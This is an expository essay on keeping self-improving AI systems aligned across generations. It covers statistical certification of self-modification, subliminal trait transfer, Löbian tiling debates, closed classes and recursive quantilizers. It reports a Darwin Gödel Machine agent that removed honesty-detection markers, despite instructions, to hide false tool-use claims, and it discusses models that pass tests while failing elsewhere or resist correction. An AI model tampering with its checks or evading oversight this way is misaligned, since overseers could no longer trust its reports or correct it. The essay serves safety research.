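Better checks slow the buildup of risk but don't stop it. If each check has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error reaches 63% after 1,000 generations. According to Gumbau Mezquita, current industry practice is closest to a similar scheme, which certifies the system with, say, 99.9% confidence, lets it change once, and certifies it again.

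The total can stay bounded if the permitted error shrinks from one check to the next. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, develop this idea for systems that modify themselves. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. If δ is the total error that the developers will tolerate, one suitable allowance for the k-th test is

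```
α_k = δ / (k(k + 1))
```

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the terms cancel in pairs and the allowances never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are. With δ = 5%, the first test may wrongly approve a candidate with probability 2.5%, the second with probability 0.83%, and so on. The chance of at least one wrong approval is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the errors are related, so it never exceeds 5%.

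A test can meet its allowance, α_k, by placing a series of bets. It starts with a stake of 1 and compares the candidate with the current system on one fresh task after another. After each task, it multiplies the stake by 1 + X/2, where X is the candidate's score minus the current system's and lies between −1 and 1. A win by a full point multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss by a full point halves it. If the candidate is no better on average, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α_k is at most α_k. The test therefore approves the candidate if the stake reaches 1/α_k.

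The table shows what this requires when δ is 5%. The last column adapts the method to rare failures, giving the number of tests a successor must pass without failure to rule out, within the allowance, a failure rate of one in a million or more.

| Test | Allowance | Full-point wins in a row needed | Tests without failure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 10 | 3.7 million |
| 10th | 0.045% | 19 | 7.7 million |
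| 100th | 0.0005% | 31 | 12.2 million |

The evidence needed grows slowly as the allowance shrinks, because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance. But real candidates don't win every comparison, and small improvements become hard to confirm. In one setting that Wu and colleagues examined, with a limit of 512 comparisons per test, a candidate that was better by 0.1 on average passed 29% of the time with a 5% allowance. With the smaller allowance for the tenth test, it passed 5% of the time.

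The system can even stop approving new candidates altogether. Suppose no set of test results is more than 1,000 times as likely for a good candidate as for one that is no improvement. A good candidate then passes the k-th test with probability at most 1,000 times α_k. With δ = 5%, these probabilities add up to at most 50, so the expected number of approvals is at most 50 even if the system runs forever. Developers can avoid this limit by collecting stronger evidence over time.

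Wu and colleagues tried the method on a numerical problem where they knew the true quality of every candidate. Each of 2,000 runs had 40 rounds of proposed changes. When a quick screen on eight tasks was the only check, 76.5% of runs adopted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the shrinking allowance, none did, and the final system solved slightly more of the tasks (77.7% against 75.8%), but the method took about nine times as many comparisons. A test with a fixed 5% allowance also made no errors and needed fewer comparisons than the shrinking allowance. The experiment therefore supports careful testing more than the shrinking allowance, whose advantage should appear over longer sequences.

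The guarantee holds only if the developers fix the candidate before collecting the evidence used to judge it, and keep the test, its data and the record of used allowance where the system can't change them. Wu and colleagues permit a system to modify itself but not these protected parts, and a change to the test needs a separate justification. The guarantee would therefore not cover a system that redesigned its own checker.

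The guarantee is also about average scores, and the paper states that it doesn't bound catastrophic losses. A successor can score better on average and still occasionally do something terrible. The last column of the table addresses failures directly, but it still doesn't establish P. Like a clean training record, it supports confidence only for a limited period of use in situations that resemble the tests.

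### Certificates around a frozen model

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds error allowances into a complete software agent. The underlying language model is frozen, so the agent can change only the parts around it. One of these parts chooses among short strategy instructions. Another, the harness, contains the prompts, tools, memory and step limits. A controller outside the agent decides which changes to adopt and records each decision with the error allowance it used.

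Freezing the model limits what can change between generations. The controller can measure how far a new version has moved from the last one, and it can always restore the earlier version. The checks are also easier, because they only select among behaviours that the frozen model can already produce. If the agent could retrain the model, a change might introduce abilities or objectives that earlier checks didn't cover. But a frozen model doesn't guarantee that the agent is harmless. If the model already has an unwanted objective, a new prompt or tool may let the agent act on it.

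To test a change to the harness, the controller runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It then calculates an "anytime-valid" lower bound on the improvement, which stays valid however often the controller checks the results and whenever it stops. With an ordinary test, someone who keeps checking and stops at the first good result will approve too many bad changes. The controller also subtracts a correction for the change's effect on the distribution of scores and adopts the change only if the result stays above a small tolerated loss.

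The allowance for the k-th change, with δ again for the total, is

```
δ / (Z k log²(k + 1)),    where Z ≈ 3.39
```

These allowances also add up to δ, even with no fixed limit on the number of changes. Sengupta notes that replacing Z with 2, an obvious alternative, makes the total 1.69 times what was intended, so a stated limit of 5% would really be about 8.5%.

In Sengupta's experiments, this check rejected every change to the harness, so switching it on left the agent's configuration the same. The agent solved 29 of 52 software repair tasks with all the new algorithms switched off and 36 with only this check switched on, but the seven extra solutions were due to luck, not the check.

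The full system solved 34 tasks, but it ran without the check because a round of testing took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for all the other controllers together. The gains are therefore no evidence that the check can guide an agent safely through many generations. Sengupta also describes the guarantees for the whole loop as open conjectures. The individual statistical tools are sound, but nobody has proved that they remain sound when the agent produces the proposals and each accepted change alters the data for the next test.

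### When systems are selected for passing the check

One reason for caution is that a system proposing changes can learn what passes the tests. Suppose A proposes 100 useless changes, and each has a 1% chance of looking good on the same test tasks. If A keeps the highest scorer, it will often keep a change that looked good only by luck. If A also sees the results and uses them to design its next proposals, its successors will become increasingly suited to those tasks.

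*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested agents that revise their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows, using two language models on question-answering and programming tasks. A simple rule kept any change that scored higher than the current version on a fixed set of validation tasks. On average, 46% of the changes it accepted were not real improvements. With the paper's statistical check, the figure fell to 2.8%.

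Before each comparison, the check calculates the probability that the next task has already appeared in an earlier test, and raises the required evidence in proportion. The proof assumes that reusing tasks inflates a bad candidate's results by no more than a chosen amount. If the agent became better at exploiting the tasks, the inflation might exceed that amount, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

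Gao and colleagues also control a different kind of error than Wu and colleagues do. They limit the expected *proportion* of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad, which lets the agent adopt more of the useful changes. If that proportion is 5% and the agent adopts 200 changes, about ten would be bad on average. This may be reasonable if a bad change only lowers the agent's score for a while. It would be a poor standard for P, since a single deceptive successor could cause lasting harm.

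Selecting systems because they pass tests can also hide failures outside those tests. Gumbau Mezquita constructs an infinite sequence of systems in which developers test system number t on inputs 0 to t. Each system answers those inputs correctly and all later ones wrongly, so every generation gets a perfect score despite being unsafe. The construction requires knowing the tests in advance. If the developers fixed the system first and then chose inputs at random from a much larger range, they would notice the problem almost at once. This is a strong argument for the fresh evidence that Wu and colleagues require, but fresh tests would still miss very rare failures and systems that behave well only when they recognise a test.

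The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues described in 2025, replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark tests. It starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of that agent's descendants. It repeatedly picks an agent from the archive, has it modify its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. The underlying language models stay frozen here too. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on one set of software repair tasks rose from 20% to 50%. The agents had improved their own tools, such as by adding better ways to view and edit files.

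The researchers also tried to use the method to reduce a form of dishonesty in which an agent claims to have run a tool when it hasn't. They detected this with special markers in the agent's records. One descendant earned a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions not to touch them, so false claims could continue undetected. This violates the second condition that Wu and colleagues set, since the agent could change part of its own test. A smaller error allowance wouldn't have helped, because the score no longer measured honesty.

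### Traits that pass through unrelated data

If A trains B instead of rewriting code, the developers might inspect the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that this can miss traits that B inherits from A. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't numbers in the right format, then trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named the owl over 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

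Harmful traits passed on in the same way. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the output of a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of a set of open-ended questions. The original model gave none, and students of ordinary teachers gave almost none.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers contained no hidden message about owls that any reader could learn to decode. Instead, imitating the teacher's output shifts the student's parameters in the direction the teacher's had moved. The researchers proved a version of this for a single small step of gradient descent when both models start from the same parameters. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues later found, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal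 Learning* (2025), that the transfer depends heavily on a few points in the text where teachers with different traits would have continued differently. Small changes such as paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed the transfer.

The researchers chose the traits in these experiments, so they knew what to test for in the student. Developers checking B wouldn't have that advantage if A had picked up an objective nobody had noticed. They could reduce the risk by training B from a different base model, but a builder that improves itself will often start from its own parameters. In that case, evidence that the training data is harmless can't replace tests of B, and any doubts about A are also a reason to doubt B.

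## Does inner alignment need the whole tower?

Developers who check each successor as it appears always have another generation to check. If they want a guarantee before A starts work, they need the hereditary property H, because checking any fixed number of levels leaves the next one unchecked. Researchers disagree about whether such a guarantee is necessary, a debate that began years before anyone used the term "mesa-optimizer".

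Inner alignment concerns only A's own objective, so an inner-aligned A can still build a bad B by mistake. But developers want inner alignment so that they can leave A running, and whether they can depends partly on what A builds.

### Billions of small changes

*the inefficiency of theoretical discovery*, a forum post from late 2013, presented MIRI's research as evidence that theoretical progress can be easy in neglected areas. In the comments, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on AI and program verification, replied that the Löbian obstacle was a strange place to start. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without running into Löb's theorem, and he saw no argument that AI systems would be different. Engineers also routinely prove facts about programs, even though no method works for all programs.

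Christiano agreed that the post overstated one of his own results, but he defended the problem because nobody had a formal framework for reasoning of the form "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He added that people seem to reason this way, which suggests that a framework exists but that nobody understands it yet.

Benja Fallenstein answered Steinhardt with a thought experiment. Suppose a working software copy of Steinhardt's brain tries to make itself superintelligent while keeping its values. It makes billions of mostly small changes to itself and judges each one by careful but imperfect human reasoning. Fallenstein expected the copy either to end up broken or with very different values, or to realise that it couldn't be confident enough in each change and stop long before the billionth. Formally verified proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to be confident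 enough in most of the changes.

If each of a billion changes had less than a one in a hundred billion chance of going wrong, the total risk would be below 1%. Human judgement about something as complicated as a mind is far less reliable than that.

A proof can also mislead, because the theory T might be unsound or the formula for "keeps its values" might not mean what the developers intended. But these risks don't grow with the number of changes. If T is sound and the formula is right, that holds for all billion changes, whereas case-by-case judgement brings a new chance of error each time. This is a good reason to want a proof, or any other argument that covers all the changes at once.

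The thought experiment also assumes that nobody can undo a mistake. A copy whose values had changed might not want to restore the old ones, but an outside observer with a backup could.

Fallenstein asked whether Steinhardt expected that reasoning closer to human reasoning than to logic could be safe enough for self-modification. Steinhardt said yes, with some hedges. Fallenstein thought this unlikely and wondered how anyone would find such a method, since AI research wouldn't automatically arrive at a safe one. Neither could point to a working example, so the exchange leaves open whether only proof can provide enough confidence.

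In 2023, a forum writer made a similar case about simulated agents. A model that can simulate people can simulate someone who plans, and the writer argued that this is no different from creating a planner. Simulated agents might run their own simulations to solve problems, so there could be agents within agents to an unknown depth. The writer wanted all of them to be aligned and doubted that this could be formally guaranteed without overcoming the Löbian obstacle. The alternatives were to find a strong informal argument that agents at any depth would be aligned, or to limit the depth.

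Simulated agents are a weaker example of the need for the tower than separate programs are. This is because they share the computing budget of the model that runs them, and property P for that model already covers what they do through its outputs. The tower becomes necessary when an output starts a new program elsewhere.

### A class that successors cannot leave

Developers can avoid judging successors one at a time if they restrict what A may build. Suppose K is a class of systems, and a program called the recogniser tests whether a system belongs to it. The developers prove three things:

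```
1.  Every system in K has P.
2.  Every system in K builds only what the recogniser accepts.
3.  The recogniser accepts only systems in K.
```

By induction, every descendant of a system in K is also in K, so every system in K has H. T can prove this for all generations in one finite argument. Löb's theorem doesn't block the argument because no line requires that whatever T proves is true. Line 3 is about one fixed program, and T can prove that program correct just as it might prove a sorting program correct.

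Steinhardt made a proposal of this kind. The AI chooses its own modifications, so it can choose ones that are easy to verify. He suggested dividing the possible states of the world into finitely many pieces and listing a step from one piece to another whenever some state in the first could lead to some state in the second. A finite search of these steps then shows whether the system could ever reach a forbidden piece.

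Suppose a planner runs an electric van, no job uses more than 20% of the battery, and the van must never run out of charge on the road. The pieces are "above half", "half or less" and "empty". A planner that takes jobs only when the charge is above half, and otherwise recharges, can never reach "empty", so the check accepts it. A planner that also takes jobs at 40% is just as safe, but the check rejects it because 40% and 1% are in the same piece. With a finer division, the check could accept this planner, but someone would have to devise that division and prove it correct.

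Another commenter described an AI that uses a robot arm to bake cakes in a box containing a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module, assumed to be bug-free, vetoes any plan with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button. The AI may rewrite its own code, including the module, if the module approves. The commenter asked whether the module would really refuse to let the AI replace bubble sort with merge sort, a faster sorting method.

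The answer depends on what the module has to prove. If it has to prove that the rewritten AI will never press the button, the module needs to trust its own later judgements, and the obstacle applies. If it only has to prove that the rewrite won't change what the AI does, it can prove that both sorting methods always produce the same list. Rewrites that don't change behaviour therefore form a safe but restrictive class. Even a faster sort may change behaviour if the extra speed lets the AI finish plans it would otherwise have abandoned.

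Fallenstein thought that Steinhardt's methods worked for reasoning about the precise behaviour of a program that one can examine. But the task was to create a program that creates another, which creates another, which goes out into the world and looks for the best use of whatever hardware it finds. The millionth AI in the line might use design principles that the first could not understand. The first could then approve it only by a general argument that each AI builds only safe AIs, and the obstacle arises in that argument.

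The two sides had different successors in mind. A closed class provides a complete guarantee, but it excludes every design its developers didn't allow for. If A could move to a larger class whenever T proved that class safe and closed, A would be much like the earlier builder, which required a proof in T that whatever it built had H. T can't prove that such a builder has H. The developers can approve each extension because they believe T is sound. If A has to extend the class alone, it needs to justify the same belief.

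A useful recogniser is also difficult to write for trained networks. It could easily confirm that a network has a certain size or sits behind an output filter, but this would show that the network has P only if those features guaranteed P. Nobody knows how to recognise the absence of deception from such features.

### Keeping the top level fixed

Developers could also keep the learning algorithm fixed while the systems it produces change. When Demski advertised for partners to work on tiling, a commenter suggested that the Löbian obstacle might make the problem harder than necessary. The commenter preferred to study learning algorithms that have a "fixed meta level" but are general enough to produce very powerful systems. Deep learning is an example, since gradient descent stays the same however capable the network becomes. An argument about what such an algorithm produces would not have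 to cover changes to the algorithm itself.

Demski himself had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought tiling results based on probability could be strong enough, and that proving safety properties of a system as a whole was better than proving every action safe. But he was more pessimistic about the fixed level. If developers don't know what algorithm a network has learned, they can't rule out agents inside it with their own opinions about self-improvement. Studying what the network would eventually converge to doesn't solve this, because convergence takes too long in any interesting system.

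The commenter replied that good informal guarantees would show that any misaligned parts were too limited and contained to start improving themselves. The commenter also thought inner alignment was very hard and that people weren't currently competent enough to work out suitable training methods within two decades.

Keeping gradient descent fixed doesn't restrict what the trained network builds. The network can still write B, and B can train C, without any change to the algorithm that produced the network. To restrict successors, the fixed level has to control every route by which new systems come into use, as a frozen test does when every change must pass it. The fixed level is then the recogniser of a closed class, and the reliability of successors is limited by how well it screens them.

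### Leaving the problem to the model

The developers may not have to solve the problem for later generations. If A is aligned and at least as good at alignment research as they are, it can work out how to align B. Christiano expressed this hope when commenting on the argument that the smallest circuit for a task may run an unsafe search. He wrote that a model doing risky work internally should take the same precautions as its makers, and that the aim was to leave the model "in as good a place as we are".

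His example shows how training might encourage this. Suppose the developers have a safe way to search for models, perhaps by penalising computation, and use it to find a model M. They ask M for a long-range forecast that nobody can check yet. M runs an *unsafe* search for a smaller model, X, that does well on past data, and outputs X's forecast.

The best evidence for the forecast is X's record on past data. But M could have used the safe search instead and found another model, X*, with a similar record. When X and X* disagree, an evaluator who knows why the developers use safe search will expect X* to be right. M therefore gets a better evaluation if it uses the safe search too.

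This works only if the safe search performs about as well as the unsafe one and the evaluator understands why it is safer. Christiano wasn't sure it would work. He was also discussing honest answers in a low-stakes setting, where mistakes are tolerable, whereas P has to exclude intolerable ones.

Barnett's essay *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* gives a reason to worry about the stage at which A delegates to a successor. Barnett calls the match between their objectives Level 2, after outer alignment (Level 0) and inner alignment (Level 1). For example, natural selection favors reproduction, but it produced humans, who also pursue happiness. A human might build an AI to maximise a factory's paperclip output, and that AI might build something with yet another goal. Barnett compares this to a game of telephone, in which each step takes the objective further from the original.

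A model with little competence can't build another optimizer, so there is nothing at Level 2 to align. A highly competent model can align what it builds and has a strong incentive to, because a powerful optimizer with different goals would interfere with the model's goals. The danger is therefore greatest at intermediate competence, when a model can build an optimizer but can't control it, or fails to account for the risk of building it. Barnett thought it fairly likely that models would become more competent as training continued and pass through this range.

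If Barnett is right, the later levels of the tower could be safer than the early ones, since more competent builders would make fewer mistakes. But a more competent builder usually builds a more capable successor, which may be harder to align. The argument holds only if builders get better at aligning successors faster than the task gets harder, and Barnett doesn't show that they would.

Barnett concluded that developers should avoid mesa-optimizers altogether. Commenters objected that this was unrealistic because powerful AI needs to plan, and that developers would have to align the whole series. In 2023, Barnett added a note calling the essay confused. He wrote that avoiding mesa-optimizers no longer seemed a coherent aim and sounded like never building powerful AI. He thought the essay had come close to an important problem, robust delegation, without contributing much to it. He rejected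 his earlier advice in the note but didn't mention the argument about competence.

The commenter who proposed "hereditary" solutions, in which each model aligns its successors and teaches them to do the same, was more optimistic, arguing that the methods that align the first model might also align the optimizers it builds. People might then be able to control optimizers soon after they could create them. The commenter was more worried about detecting optimizers that emerged by chance. Barnett answered that researchers didn't yet understand optimizers well enough to rely on this approach. The commenter replied that avoiding all mesa-optimization didn't look much easier.

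Delegation needs something like a hereditary solution, which each generation of AI systems passes on to the next. Otherwise the developers have only postponed the problem by a generation. Passing the solution on is an inductive step like the one in the closed-class argument, but it relies on confidence in each generation's judgement, not on proof.

### Only the systems that training can reach

The recursion problem is that a model gone wrong makes a bad overseer of itself. Hubinger's answer is that oversight only has to work along the paths that training could take. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* separately treats the oversight problem, which is how to enable an overseer that behaves acceptably to correct a model that doesn't.

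Hubinger expected progress on oversight to help with recursion. If the overseer gets better at finding faults, or needs less work to find them, the model can be allowed to change more between inspections. He also thought people would probably have to take part, at least at first, to keep the overseer more capable and better aligned than the model.

The main objection is that A may build B after training has ended, when the developers no longer have a series of slightly older versions to compare. One of Hubinger's hard cases is a model that isn't deceptive now but would become so with more time to think or more information. The overseer has to show that no situation the model might meet in use, including building a successor, would make it deceptive.

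Relaxed adversarial training offers a partial answer, because the adversary can describe a situation without producing it. Nobody can write an input containing the factors of RSA-2048, the large number from the earlier example, but the adversary can easily describe it as "an input that contains the factors". The overseer estimates how likely such an input is to come up and how likely the model is to misbehave if it does. Multiplying the two gives the risk from that situation.

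The same method could cover a successor that doesn't exist yet. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will ask A to train a planner for a new city, and a 0.1% chance that A will then produce one that lies to customers. The risk of A producing a lying planner is 0.05%. But to estimate what that planner will build, the overseer has to imagine a further situation involving a system nobody has seen. The estimates are likely to get worse with each generation. For successors built after training, Hubinger's approach therefore supports more confidence about the next few generations than about the whole line.

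### Learning at every level at once

Demski wanted to avoid stopping at any particular level. His earlier essay proposed a single learner that accepts feedback about its answers, about how it learns, about how it learns to learn, and so on. *Recursive Quantilizers II* revises this proposal using a deliberately weak kind of optimizer.

A *quantilizer* starts with a distribution of options that people consider fairly safe, such as things a careful person might do. It ranks the options by a value function and picks at random from the top fraction, q. Suppose an option from the original distribution is catastrophic with probability c. Even if all the catastrophic options rank at the top, the quantilizer picks one with probability at most

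```
c / q
```

With c at one in a million and q at 1%, the risk is at most one in ten thousand.

In Demski's design, each option is a question-answering system that can answer ordinary questions and also supply a value function and a safe distribution for choosing other systems. People supply the first value function and safe distribution, and the systems chosen in each round supply them for the next. The ideal result is an equilibrium, where another round would change nothing. The infinite series then reduces to the single condition that the process keeps choosing the same kinds of system.

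But an equilibrium isn't necessarily good. If every system sought red objects and approved only others that did the same, the process would be just as stable. The result depends on where the process starts, so people have to give it enough of the right feedback at the beginning.

Repetition also weakens the safety bound. In the simplest case, each round starts from a distribution as risky as the last round's output, and the bound rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, then one in a hundred. After three rounds it is 100%, which guarantees nothing. Demski hoped that catastrophe detection would improve with each round, so that the risks would shrink and add up to a small total, but he couldn't see how to show that they would shrink fast enough.

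In a comment, he suggested starting with systems close to one that already works, accepting only improvements, and perhaps requiring each round to halve the chance of catastrophe. But "close" is hard to define, because a system might give almost the same answers as the original and still choose a successor with the opposite values. A measure of closeness would have to compare the systems' answers, then the answers of the successors they would choose, then those of the next generation, and so on. Defining closeness therefore requires the same kind of tower, and each added level makes suitable systems harder to find.

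A reviewer summarising the work for the *Alignment Newsletter* questioned whether all the levels were necessary. People often overlook things when they think at a high level of abstraction, so they may not be able to give useful feedback there. The reviewer asked whether Demski would accept a system limited to five levels if people could give no useful feedback above the fifth.

Demski replied that the system only had to be able to use feedback at every level. For example, it could learn from feedback at lower levels that manipulating people is bad, and apply this at all levels. If people couldn't keep six levels in mind, the system should reason as if it had the feedback they would give if their memories were better. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* also stresses sharing information between levels. Without it, the system would stay very uncertain about the higher levels, and a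 system that doesn't know how to learn can hardly learn anything at the lower levels either.

The reviewer agreed that some property has to survive whenever an AI modifies itself, learns something or makes a successor, but it could be a modest one. For instance, the AI could return to a safe default policy in any situation outside an approved list, which the developers could extend over time. If the AI became less useful because the list was too short, they would notice and fix it.

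The reviewer also doubted that a method has to work for arbitrarily capable systems. It could be enough to handle systems well beyond human ability and then use those systems to design the next method. This would work only if developers could still correct a failure when they saw one, so it would not work for systems that hide their aims until correction is impossible. Demski thought that even a system slightly smarter than any human, with slightly wrong values, could be very dangerous. It might gradually change people's values or steer alignment research in its own favor.

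Demski presented learning at all levels partly as an interesting goal and partly as necessary unless someone finds a real solution at a finite level. He argued that it is necessary because the same problems have appeared at each level so far, and researchers have been tempted to deal with them by adding another level. This is a good reason to look for a general solution, but it doesn't show that no finite solution exists. A closed class is a finite solution for the successors it allows.

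### What "need" can mean

Whether inner alignment needs the whole tower depends on how strong a guarantee the developers want and on what A may build:

| | Successors from a closed class | Successors of any design |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | One induction proves H for every member. | No fixed number of levels is enough, and a builder that relies on proofs in T can't prove in T that equally strong builders of its kind have H. |
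| Confidence | The developers need good evidence that the class is safe and that nothing can leave it. | The developers need good reason to expect each generation to be aligned and able to align the next. |

The claim is true if the developers want proof that no descendant will ever act unacceptably, because that is what H means. With a closed class, they can prove H without checking each level separately. If A may build anything it can justify, the developers still need H, but A can't prove H of its equals in their shared theory. An outsider can still prove H in a stronger theory, or accept it because they believe T is sound.

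Developers who want confidence instead of proof may not need to consider every generation in advance. They can inspect successors as they appear, so an approval has to hold only until the next inspection, provided that they can still correct any fault they find. If A and its successors could produce three generations between inspections, the developers need confidence in P, Pmeta, Pmetameta and P3. The number of levels therefore depends on how quickly systems build successors and how often people can intervene. It becomes unlimited if the developers hand over control permanently, or if a successor could prevent them from intervening again.
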